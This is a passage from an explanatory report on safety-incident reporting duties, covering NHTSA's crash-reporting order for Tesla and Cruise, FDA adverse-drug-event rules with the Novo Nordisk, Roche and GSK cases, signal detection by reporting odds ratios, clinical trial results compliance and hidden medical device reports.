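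NHTSA replaced the letter on 10 October and moved the deadline for Tesla's answers from 6 to 21 November. The new letter has sharper questions about how Tesla learned of the crashes. Tesla had entered sources on the late reports that included "Data Privacy Request", "Employee Verbal Notification" and "NTSB". The last suggests that Tesla learned of at least one crash from federal accident investigators.

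But the agency dropped its most demanding question. In September it had cited information that Tesla's reports might omit some crashes described in consumer claims, and had told the company to list every such crash since August 2021, with the vehicle's identification number and any related lawsuits. In October it instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, and in particular what the company does when its own data do not support the customer's account. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company blamed on a drunk driver. The agency had cited a newspaper article about that crash.

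The dispute over customers' accounts exposes a weak point in the order. Under NHTSA's definition of notice, companies must act on unverified allegations about the crash itself and its consequences, such as a death or a deployed airbag. The definition doesn't explicitly include an allegation that automation was engaged, so a manufacturer could argue that a crash isn't reportable if its data show the automation was off, even if the driver's family alleges otherwise. NHTSA takes a stricter view on its website, saying that a company must report whether or not it has verified or agrees with the information. This view is safer, because otherwise the manufacturer decides, using data only it holds, which allegations the regulator will see.

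By early December 2026, neither Tesla's answers nor any finding or penalty appeared to be public. If NHTSA treated all 123 reports as separate violations at the current rate, the fine would grow by about $3.4 million a day and reach the $139.4 million maximum in 41 days. Tesla would therefore owe the same amount whether the reports were six weeks or six months late. GM and Honda benefited in the same way from a $35 million cap.

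Tesla can reasonably defend its overall record. Its connected cars detect more crashes than most, so a raw count may make it look more dangerous than it is, and NHTSA warns about such counts in general. This difference also partly explains the audit. Tesla searched its old data and filed the crashes it found, which allowed NHTSA to compare the date of each crash with the date of its report and see which reports were late. A manufacturer whose cars transmit nothing has no old data to search, and so no late reports to explain. If the audit leads to a heavy fine for the late reports alone, other companies may conclude that it is safer not to search their old data.

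This defence doesn't cover crashes that Tesla had already heard about from customers, lawyers or journalists. It also doesn't excuse a reporting system that could fail for months without anyone at the company noticing.

### Tesla's confidentiality claims

Anyone can download the crash reports, but the narrative is usually blank in Tesla's. Tesla claims confidentiality for all three fields where the order allows it, including the narrative and the software version. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, generally leaves its narratives readable.

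In 2025, after the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the withheld data, Tesla told the court that competitors could use the data to work out how well each version of its hardware and software performed. This argument has some merit for the software version, since a rival could match versions to crashes and see which changes had helped. It is a much weaker reason for withholding a whole crash narrative, because narratives include the kind of facts that appear in a police report, such as which car turned left and whether it was dark.

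The order requires companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow. To withhold part of a narrative, a company must bracket the specific words and send NHTSA's lawyers a letter of justification and a certificate. But the text stays hidden until the chief counsel rules on the claim, and one letter can cover every report the company files at the same time, so a company loses little by making a broad claim. Companies would have more reason to keep claims narrow if the claims expired after, say, 60 days unless NHTSA upheld them.

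Redaction also keeps the information from state governments. NHTSA told state transport departments in 2026 that it cannot release confidential material to them. California officials, who license robotaxis in the state, learned what had happened in the Cruise crash only because another agency told them.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and she was seriously injured.

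Cruise was one of the companies served with the order. If a crash put a pedestrian in hospital, the company had to file a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. Cruise filed both but left out of both that its vehicle had dragged the pedestrian.

On 3 October, Cruise staff also held video calls with officials from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the city, among others. The staff described the first collision and the braking but did not mention what happened next. Cruise had given journalists the same incomplete account overnight, and it kept doing so after its managers had seen the full video.

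The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and GM and published its report in January 2024. It found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the call with the DMV. Cruise's staff had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly or to the end. Nobody at Cruise then told them what they had missed. The firm found no evidence that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials.

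Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies it was investigating, and its conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cruise's admission to prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. A bad internet connection might explain what officials saw on a call, but it cannot explain a false written report, which Cruise's staff had time to check against a video they had already watched.

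The DMV said that the footage it saw at its first meeting with Cruise, on 3 October, ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the second movement from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the complete video and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV everything at the first meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

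| Authority | What Cruise told it at first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Described the crash on a call; according to the DMV, the video ended at the first stop | Suspended the driverless permits, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services | Gave an account without the dragging, and corrected it on 19 October | $112,500 penalty, June 2024 |
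| NHTSA | Left the dragging out of the one-day report and the ten-day update | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision, September 2024 |
| Justice Department | Not applicable: the charge concerned the report to NHTSA | $500,000 penalty and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 |

The penalties came to $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company owned by GM. NHTSA's share was about 1% of the maximum for a related series of violations. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country within days, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Concealment did not cause all of this, since the crash and the unsafe manoeuvre would have hurt Cruise anyway. But the DMV could stop the business within weeks, while the fines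 took eight to thirteen months.

The order required Cruise to give a written account of the crash, and both federal penalties were based on that account. Officials would have found it much harder to penalize Cruise for vague remarks on a video call with a bad connection. The order did not help reveal the omission, however, because nothing in Cruise's two reports would have led a reader to suspect one.

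Cruise knew about the dragging within hours, so a shorter deadline would not have helped, but a better form might have. The order now requires companies to update a report when they learn something new about certain listed fields, which include the car's movement before the crash but not after it. What a car does after an impact therefore belongs in the narrative, where a company can easily omit it or claim confidentiality. A separate question about whether the car moved again after the first impact would have forced Cruise either to disclose the dragging or to give a plainly false answer.

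### What the crash data can and cannot show

Before 2021, NHTSA learned of automated-driving crashes irregularly, and some companies told it much more than others. It now expects about 3,700 reports a year on partial automation and 5,400 on automated driving systems, and says the partial-automation reports have informed numerous investigations. In October 2024, for example, it began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports under the order described crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare, while Full Self-Driving software was engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The order works fairly well for identifying possible defects to investigate, because four similar crashes are enough to justify questions even if nobody knows how many others went unreported.

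Researchers mostly cannot use the crash data to tell whether one system is safer than another, or safer than a human driver. They can see the company, the model, the month, the type of road and what the car hit, and where the narrative is public they can often tell how the crash unfolded. They can also look for patterns within one company's reports, though a change in how that company detects crashes could produce a pattern too.

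Waymo publishes the distance its cars cover without a driver, so its researchers could calculate the rate of reported crashes over 56.7 million miles and compare it with that of human drivers. Outsiders can check this work because the crash reports are also public. They cannot do the same for most partial automation, because the manufacturers publish no comparable mileage and never learn of many crashes. Even if the manufacturers published mileage, the resulting crash rates would still omit the crashes they don't know about.

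Rule changes also make trends hard to follow. A fall in reported partial-automation crashes after June 2025 could mean that the systems improved, or only that a tow no longer triggers a report. In 2026 NHTSA declined to alter the 30-second window, partly because doing so would make new reports harder to compare with old ones, though its earlier changes to the reporting triggers had already made comparison harder. Researchers can partly correct for this by removing the discontinued categories from the older data, if the old reports are detailed enough to identify them.

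NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, some companies also misreported partial automation as an automated driving system, or the reverse. The agency is working with them to correct this. Until it has, comparisons between the two kinds of system are doubtful, since a few misclassified reports could noticeably change a small company's figures. These errors matter more since 2025, because the classification now determines whether a company must report a crash that ends only in a tow. A company that wrongly classified its automated driving system as partial automation could leave out these crashes, along with all those that cause only property damage, and each report it did file would still look complete.

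## Drug makers and the fifteen-day report of side effects

If a patient falls ill while taking a drug and the manufacturer hears about it, the illness counts as an adverse event whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this rule, which dates from 1985. It makes it much harder for American drug makers to dispute whether an event is reportable than it is for Tesla, which may be able to argue that a crash is not reportable if its own data contradict the driver's account. Drug companies still lose some reports and send others months late.

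### What a company must report

eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the official text of the rule, gives a company 15 calendar days to tell FDA about an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected. An event is serious if the patient dies, is at immediate risk of dying, is hospitalized or kept in hospital longer, suffers lasting disability, or has a child with a birth defect. Other events can count as serious if a doctor judges that the patient may need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes.

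An event is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. If the label mentions only hepatitis, for example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. The test is easy to apply because it depends on a printed document, not on what a pharmacologist would have predicted. Once a company adds a reaction to the label, later cases no longer need an urgent report, which is reasonable because doctors then have the warning.

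The 15 days start when the company first receives the information, from any source in any country, whereas GM's five days start when it decides that something is wrong. A drug company must also investigate each urgent case promptly, report any new information within another 15 days, and keep a record of failed attempts to learn more.

Less urgent cases go into periodic reports, due every three months for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. The company must keep its records for ten years. If it fails to keep them or to report, FDA can withdraw the drug's approval. Withdrawal would cost the maker of a successful drug far more than any fine in the car cases, but it would also take the drug away from patients, so the threat is not very credible. Separate rules cover medical devices and the publication of trial results.

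Many of these events have nothing to do with the drug, and a company is allowed to deny that its report is an admission that the drug caused harm. This is a weak safe harbour because it does not bar others from using the report as evidence. The rule is also less strict about studies that a company runs after approval, requiring an urgent report of a case only if the company concludes that there is a reasonable possibility the drug caused it.

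The EU's medicines directive also gives companies 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction after learning of it, whether or not the label lists it. They have 90 days for non-serious suspected reactions that occur in the EU. The directive requires suspicion, but not proof, that the drug caused the reaction, whereas the US rule also covers events that nobody attributes to the drug. In *Roche v SOS for Health*, a High Court judgment in London, Carr (2014) describes how national inspectors check compliance. They visit companies routinely, sometimes unannounced, and can examine the safety records of a company and its contractors.

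### How a report gets lost

Suppose an American woman has been taking a migraine tablet for two months when her liver fails. The tablet has been on sale for six years, and its label warns only of raised liver enzymes. Her husband phones the manufacturer on 3 March. Her illness counts as serious because she is in hospital, and as unexpected because it is much worse than the label's warning. The manufacturer therefore has until 18 March to report it.

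| Date | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3 March | The family or a doctor contacts the manufacturer or FDA | Nobody makes the connection with the tablet, or nobody calls |
| 3 March | A call-centre agent records the caller, the patient, the drug and the reaction | The agent leaves out the patient's details, and staff reject the case as incomplete |
| 4 March | Staff accept the case whatever its cause | The husband says he blames a virus, and staff cancel the case |
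| 6 March | Staff classify the case as serious and unexpected | Someone enters "raised liver enzymes", which is on the label, and the case waits up to 14 months for the annual report |
| By 13 March | A medical reviewer checks the case | The case sits in a queue |
| By 18 March | The manufacturer reports to FDA and asks the hospital for test results | Nobody contacts the hospital, so the report says too little about other possible causes |
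| Later | FDA adds the report to its database | The hospital has also reported the case, and one patient counts as two |

*Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median share of adverse drug reactions that went unreported was 94%. A company can't report reactions it hasn't been told about, so this figure mainly reflects the behaviour of patients and doctors.

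Several of the later failures happened at Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide. FDA inspected its US subsidiary in January and February 2025 and described the results in a warning letter, *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026). The company's written procedure let staff reject a case if the person reporting it thought the drug was not to blame. A patient who was disabled by a stroke while taking liraglutide, another of its drugs, said the stroke was unrelated to the drug, and staff rejected the case. Novo Nordisk had discovered this problem itself in April 2024. It concluded that the procedure complied with foreign rules but not American ones, yet left the wording in place when it closed the matter that December.

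Staff rejected another case, the death of a man taking semaglutide, because the record lacked a patient identifier, but FDA inspectors found the identifier in the original documents. Novo Nordisk had already replaced one call-centre contractor after similar mistakes in 2023, but the mistakes continued under the next one. In a third case, a patient called on 9 December 2024 to report suicidal thoughts. The report stayed in medical review until inspectors asked about it, and reached FDA 58 days after the call.

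The company also did not follow up with members of the public who had not explicitly agreed to further contact, even when they reported a death. No FDA rule requires such consent. A doctor told a company representative about a patient on semaglutide who had died by suicide, and FDA still had no report of the case when it sent its letter in March 2026.

Novo Nordisk told FDA that it had removed the consent requirement, was reviewing old cases and planned to have its own health professionals take the calls. FDA found these answers too vague to show that the failures would stop. Its letter gives examples but no total, so we can't tell from it what share of the company's reports were missing or late. The letter does show the value of comparing a company's original records with what it reported.

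### How often reports are late

The best count of late reports covers January 2004 to June 2014. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events*, examined about 1.6 million urgent reports that manufacturers sent to FDA in that period. Companies missed the 15-day deadline for 9.94% of them, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*. Those 160,383 late reports included 40,464 that involved a patient's death.

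Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*, 88.3% of death reports arrived on time, so 11.7% were late. The totals imply that about 9.5% of the other reports were late. If companies had reported deaths as promptly as other events, roughly 7,700 fewer death reports would have missed the deadline over the decade. The gap is modest, but one would expect companies to report deaths most promptly.

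Reports of deaths were still more likely to be late after the researchers accounted for the patient's age, sex and weight, whether the patient was taking several drugs, who had told the manufacturer, and whether the report was on paper. The researchers could not observe companies' motives, and they acknowledged that companies may spend longer verifying a death, although the rule gives them no extra time to do so. A researcher at Tufts University objected in BioPharma Dive that speed should not take priority over accuracy.

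The rule lets a company send an incomplete first report and correct it later, which weakens the objection that companies need time to verify reports. Almost 40,000 reports took longer than six months, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015). Verification might explain a report that arrives on day 25, but it is a poor explanation for delays that long.

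The true share of late reports was probably above 10%, because the study could include only reports that reached FDA and relied on the companies' own dates of receipt. A company could also avoid the deadline by classifying an event as not serious. Andrews notes that FDA had sent companies letters complaining about false dates and downgraded events. However, the study does not show that companies delayed reports of deaths on purpose, or that any delay harmed a patient.

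The researchers suggested tougher enforcement, or asking patients and doctors to report directly to FDA. Ma told Andrews that only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports in 2013 had gone straight to the agency. More direct reports would save time and give FDA a second list to compare with the manufacturers' reports. NHTSA's staff noticed the gap in Honda's reports through a similar comparison.

### Roche's 80,000 unassessed reports

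In early 2012, inspectors from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, made a routine visit to the British headquarters of the Swiss drug company Roche. Roche told them about some 80,000 reports that nobody had assessed to see whether they should go to European authorities. The reports included 15,161 deaths, according to the European Medicines Agency (2012), which coordinates drug safety monitoring across the EU.

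The reports came from Access Solutions, a programme run by Roche's American subsidiary Genentech to help patients with insurance and payment. Its staff and contractors recorded every patient death, whatever the cause, to manage shipments and insurance claims. Some of Roche's best-known drugs treat cancer, and many patients on such drugs die of the disease, so the figure of 15,161 is not a count of people killed by Roche's drugs. But patients and doctors also told the programme about side effects, and Roche could not know which records mattered until someone read them.

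Roche probably missed the reports because staff who dealt with insurance did not think of their files as safety data. Manufacturing Chemist's *Regulators probe Roche over drug safety reporting* says the company described the errors as unintentional. Some of Honda's missing injury claims similarly came from a customer service database.

The number of unreported events is still uncertain. In 2013 Genentech found another 1.2 million records from the programme that might contain safety information. Roche revised the original 80,000 down to 23,000 unreported events, 13,000 of them fatal, according to PharmaTimes' *Roche Kadcyla OK, drugs cleared as safe after EU probe*. The European Medicines Agency had used the same figure of 23,000 in 2012 for a separate group of suspected reactions from Roche's ordinary reporting systems.

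In November 2013 the European Medicines Agency finished reviewing the additional data on 19 drugs authorised across the EU and many others authorised nationally. It found no important new safety concerns and did not change its advice on any of the drugs. This is good evidence that no major danger was hidden in the missing reports, but much weaker evidence about whether Roche's system would have caught one.

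The legal case against Roche took longer. At the European Commission's request, the European Medicines Agency opened proceedings in October 2012 under a 2007 regulation that nobody had used before. The regulation allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual EU turnover. For Roche, the maximum was $685 million, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. The agency had no inspectors of its own and borrowed an official from the MHRA. The agency's *Infringement procedure against Roche* records that it delivered a report in April 2014, but the Commission sent the file back in July 2015 for more work on the facts. The agency delivered an updated report a year later.

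Roche also went to court over a second MHRA inspection in late 2013. It argued that the inspectors were knowingly collecting evidence for the penalty case and should have warned it, so that it could take legal advice and exercise its right to silence. Roche's witness told the court that drug companies usually treat inspections as cooperative, so they answer frankly and tend to accept findings without argument, partly in the hope of a gentler final report. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim of unfairness in December 2015, according to Monckton Chambers' *Medicines Regulator’s Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal*. Roche's argument still points to a real problem, because a company that expects its answers to support a fine has good reason to answer only through its lawyers.

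In December 2017, more than five years after the case began, the Commission closed it without a penalty, saying it was satisfied with Roche's corrective measures. Roche accepted all the inspection findings in a statement quoted in the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, in *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017), welcomed the outcome as a sign that the Commission cares more about compliance than fines.

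This has some merit, since Roche had to assess a huge backlog and rebuild part of its reporting system. But a company that expects to escape a fine by cooperating once inspectors arrive has little financial reason to search its files before they do. The proceedings were also confidential, so other companies could learn little about what Roche had done wrong.

### GSK and Avandia

In July 2012, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) pleaded guilty in the US to failing to report safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia. According to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012), GSK left data out of its annual reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007. The missing data included two studies it had done because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart.

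The offence mattered even though GSK had given FDA the data in other forms, because the annual reports let FDA's staff see in one place whether a drug still looks safe. An agency can easily overlook evidence that arrives in pieces, as NHTSA did with GM.

The fine for the missing Avandia data was $242.6 million, about three and a half times what Honda paid. It was 8% of the $3 billion GSK paid in the settlement, most of which concerned illegal marketing and drug prices. Another $657 million resolved civil claims that GSK had misrepresented Avandia's safety to doctors, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. GSK also agreed to terms letting it take back up to three years of bonuses from executives involved in serious misconduct, and requiring its US president to certify every year that the company had properly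 reported incidents. These terms could influence managers who would barely notice a fine on the company.

*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* describes three manufacturers besides GSK that faced criminal fines. They paid $1.7 billion in total, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions.

The FDA heavily restricted Avandia in 2010 after a study linked it to heart attacks and strokes. It lifted the restrictions in 2013 after concluding that the drug did not increase the risk of heart problems. The duty to report side effects cannot depend on whether the drug caused them, because regulators need the data to determine that.

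### Finding a signal in incomplete reports

Regulators cannot calculate rates from reports of side effects, just as NHTSA cannot calculate them from crash reports. Instead, they look for a drug and a reaction that appear together unusually often in the reports. Such a pair is called a signal, and it is a reason to investigate, not proof that the drug is dangerous.

A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Suppose that a few years after the husband's phone call, the database contains 401,000 reports:

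| | Liver failure | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine tablet | *a* = 40 | *b* = 960 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 4,000 | *d* = 396,000 |

Among reports on the tablet, the odds of liver failure are 40 to 960, or 0.042. Among reports on all other drugs they are 4,000 to 396,000, or 0.010. The reporting odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

(*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc* = (40 × 396,000)/(960 × 4,000) ≈ 4.1

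With only 40 cases, some of the ratio's size could be due to chance. To get the standard 95% confidence interval, analysts multiply and divide the ratio by e raised to the power 1.96√(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), which gives a range from 3.0 to 5.7. They commonly investigate a pair further when the lower end is above 1, as it is here. This would not mean that the tablet makes liver failure four times as likely, because the calculation compares reports with other reports and leaves out everyone who took the drug without trouble.

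The method can work even when most events go unreported. Let *r*ₐ, *r*_b, *r*_c and *r*_d be the shares of real events in each cell that reach the database. Analysts then see the ratio that complete reporting would give, multiplied by (*r*ₐ × *r*_d)/(*r*_b × *r*_c). The shares cancel out if only 6% of events of every kind are reported, or if doctors report all reactions to one drug, or all liver failures, more often. The ratio is distorted if people become more or less likely to report one particular reaction to one particular drug.

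| What changes | New count | Reporting odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 4.1 |
| The manufacturer loses 30 reports of liver failure with the tablet | *a* = 10 | 1.0 |
| News coverage triples reports of liver failure with the tablet | *a* = 120 | 12.4 |
| A scandal over another drug doubles reports of liver failure elsewhere | *c* = 8,000 | 2.1 |

Losing 30 reports would make the signal disappear, even though the database would still hold more than 99.99% of the reports it should have received. Overall completeness is therefore a poor guide to whether a regulator will notice a problem. A late report has the same effect as a lost one until it arrives, so it matters that companies were slower to report deaths. Indiscriminate reporting can also mislead regulators. If Roche had forwarded, as a suspected reaction, every death that its insurance programme recorded, it could have made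 some of its cancer drugs look deadlier than they were.

Publicity changes how people report side effects. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time between a reaction and its report to the FDA, before and after the agency issued a public warning. The median fell from about 328 days to 16 for the antibiotic telithromycin, and from 173 to 57 for varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. These delays include the time before the manufacturer heard about the reaction, so they do not show that anyone broke the 15-day rule. Because warnings affect reporting, a surge of reports after one is weak evidence that a drug has become more dangerous, and analysts may learn more from the reports that arrived before the warning.

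## Clinical trial results and medical devices: duties unenforced or waived

Novo Nordisk and Roche lost reports that their regulators wanted to see. The FDA bears more of the blame for two other gaps in public knowledge of medical products. It can fine companies and researchers who don't publish their clinical trial results, but as of July 2026 it had never done so. For about twenty years, it also let some medical device makers report injuries and malfunctions in files that doctors and patients could not read.

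### A deadline that anyone can check

If companies publish only the trials in which a drug worked, doctors will think it works better than it does. Congress tried to prevent this with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The sponsor of a covered trial (the company, university or person in charge of it) must post a summary of the results, including serious adverse events, on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The summary is due within one year of the last participant's final check-up for the trial's main outcome.

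The government took almost ten years to write the detailed rule, which came into force in January 2017. The first trial results were due under it a year later. The maximum fine started at $10,000 a day and had risen with inflation to $12,103 by 2019.

Outsiders can check compliance because the registry shows when a trial ended and whether its results have been submitted. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *Lancet*, 2020) analysed all 316,342 trials in the registry on 16 September 2019 and found 4,209 whose results were due under the rule.

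| Results by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Posted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Posted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not posted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The share of trial results reported on time had not risen since July 2018. In an FDA press release (2026), the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, said companies were too often "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers in the field, write in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026) that most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible.

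The *Lancet* figures mostly support the lawyers. Trials sponsored by the US government, which has no share price to protect, had the lowest on-time rate of any group (31.4%). The odds of ever reporting were 17 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest, which suggests that experience and staff matter a great deal. However, once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Some companies may have been hiding bad results, and others may have gone out of business.

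### Which trials count

For the Act's first decade, people disagreed about which trials it covered, so nobody could say with confidence who was breaking it. A 2012 study found results for 22% of trials, and a 2015 study found them for 38.3%, but DeVito and colleagues say that both studies included trials the Act did not cover.

The 2017 rule tied the definition to specific entries in the registry. The definition covers trials that test a product under FDA's authority and have some connection to the US. It leaves out phase 1 trials (the earliest tests in people), small feasibility studies of devices, and studies that only observe patients. DeVito and colleagues excluded 93% of the registry as outside the definition. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* illustrates the effect. In October 2020, the universities had 1,468 completed trials without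 results in the registry, and the study counted only four of them as breaches of the US law.

That count is probably too low, because a federal court had ruled in February 2020 that the duty also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017. The FDA still exempts a trial that ended before 18 January 2017 if the product has not been approved.

A sponsor can also postpone its deadline with a certificate of delay if FDA has not yet approved the product, or the new use of it, being tested. DeVito and colleagues left out 666 trials with certificates, about one in seven of those that would otherwise have been due. There is a reasonable case for the certificates, since doctors are not yet prescribing most of these products and early publication could help competitors. But other researchers may meanwhile be giving volunteers a similar drug without knowing how the first trial went.

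The rule sometimes covers a trial only if the trial is part of a company's application to FDA, which the registry keeps confidential. DeVito and colleagues excluded trials where this was the deciding fact, so they may have missed some violations. The rule handles errors in the public entries better, because a sponsor whose own entry makes a trial look overdue is in breach even if the entry is wrong. This gives sponsors a reason to keep their entries accurate.

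### Eight notices and no fines

FDA has to take several steps before it can fine a sponsor. It usually begins with a "pre-notice", a letter warning of possible noncompliance, and looks at the trial again after 30 days. If the results are still missing, it can issue a formal notice, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, by the law firm McDermott, puts the basic penalty at up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. The much larger daily fines can start only after the formal notice's 30 days have run out.

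Researchers who requested FDA's records obtained 58 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2021, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Wicks and Clissold put the total at 232 by April 2026, which means FDA sent about 35 a year after April 2021. At that rate, it would need more than 80 years to send one for each of the roughly 3,000 trials whose sponsors it contacted about missing results in March 2026.

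FDA issued its first formal notice in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron. In July 2026, FDA's ClinicalTrials.gov page on notices and penalties listed eight formal notices and no fines. DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019. FDA could not have collected this money at the time because it had not yet sent the notices that start the daily fines.

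The campaign group UAEM found long delays between missed deadlines and FDA's letters. In 2023 it petitioned the agency to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them. FDA (2024) refused to commit to either. It said that it must prove each violation, that a sponsor can demand a hearing and then appeal twice, and that no software can reliably tell which trials the law covers. Staff have to read confidential documents to find out, and FDA would rather assign them to work that does more for public health.

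FDA also said pre-notices work very well, and its record supports this. Only eight formal notices have followed 232 pre-notices, although FDA closed some cases because the company no longer existed. But if a letter usually produces the missing results, it is hard to see why FDA sends so few.

A few fines would probably influence many sponsors who never receive a letter. A year of daily fines at the 2019 rate comes to $4.4 million, so even a 1% chance of paying it would cost a sponsor about $44,000 on average, but so far the chance has been zero. That $44,000 would pay for a good deal of staff time spent on posting results. Everyone can see that results are missing but not what they are, so a sponsor with bad results can still gain by withholding them.

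FDA told UAEM that it had done more than 430 inspections since 2017 and found few violations of the trial-results rule. This seems inconsistent with the registry data, possibly because inspectors mostly visit experienced sponsors, who report more reliably. Fewer than 5% of pre-notices came from inspections or complaints, and FDA found most of the other cases by analysing data from the registry and its own systems.

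The agency did grant one of UAEM's requests by publishing all its past pre-notices in December 2023, and it now intends to add new ones every quarter. Oxford's Bennett Institute goes further by naming the sponsor of each overdue trial on its site *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which it was still updating in November 2026.

On 30 March 2026 FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results in the registry. That is lower than the 36.2% of 2019, but the two figures are hard to compare. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that FDA did not disclose which years it had examined. Sponsors have also had more time to report late results. In 2019 no trial in the *Lancet* study was two years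 overdue, whereas some are now more than eight years past their deadline. The share of trials with results could therefore have risen even if sponsors were no more punctual.

In October 2026 FDA sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). FDA had identified missing results from a Duchesnay trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents.

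### The device reports that outsiders could not see

Device makers have 30 days to tell FDA about a death, serious injury or malfunction linked to one of their products. FDA puts these reports in a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of faulty devices. But a programme called alternative summary reporting let some manufacturers send FDA a private spreadsheet every quarter instead of a separate report on each event.

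In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed that manufacturers had used the programme to report at least 1.1 million incidents involving about 100 devices since 2016. They still had to report deaths in MAUDE, but not serious injuries or malfunctions.

Surgical staplers, which close tissue during an operation, show how misleading the public database had become. MAUDE contained 84 reports of harm from staplers, while FDA had received nearly 10,000 through the summaries, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* (2019). Yet malfunctions were common. One surgeon who saw a stapler malfunction surveyed leading colleagues, and more than two-thirds had either experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

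FDA justified the exemption by saying the programme reduced paperwork and saved time, according to Medical Device Network (2019). It also limited the exemption to events with "well-known and well-established" risks, as the trade publication MD+DI (2019) reports. After thousands of reports of ruptured breast implants, another one probably won't teach FDA staff much, and a quarterly count is enough to show whether ruptures are becoming more common.

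This justifies using summaries but not withholding them from the public. FDA and the manufacturer may have known the risk of a stapler failing well, but a surgeon choosing between two staplers could not see how often each had failed. FDA's fifteen-day rule for drugs handles known risks better, because it relaxes the deadline only for side effects already on the label. Publishing the device spreadsheets would have given surgeons similar information at little extra cost.

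The exemption also kept reports on many of the most common pairings of device and problem out of the public data, and these were the reports researchers most needed to find signals. The manufacturers had used the exemption legally, so a check on whether they had met their reporting duties would have found nothing wrong.

On 21 June 2019 FDA released the hidden files, which went back to 1999. They held more than 600,000 summary reports with over six million records of individual events, according to RRY Publications' *FDA Digs Up Hidden Adverse Event Data* (2019). Nearly half a million concerned breast implants that had leaked, deflated or moved. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), whose investigation had exposed the use of summaries for breast implants, welcomed the release in *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* (2019).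 FDA revoked all the exemptions and said it would strengthen its public reporting programme instead, according to Inside Health Policy (2019).

### Late and undated device reports

Manufacturers still filed reports late after the exemption ended. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers the first reports of events that manufacturers sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. Of more than 4.4 million reports, 13,587 concerned deaths, about 1.55 million concerned injuries, and the rest, nearly two-thirds, concerned malfunctions.

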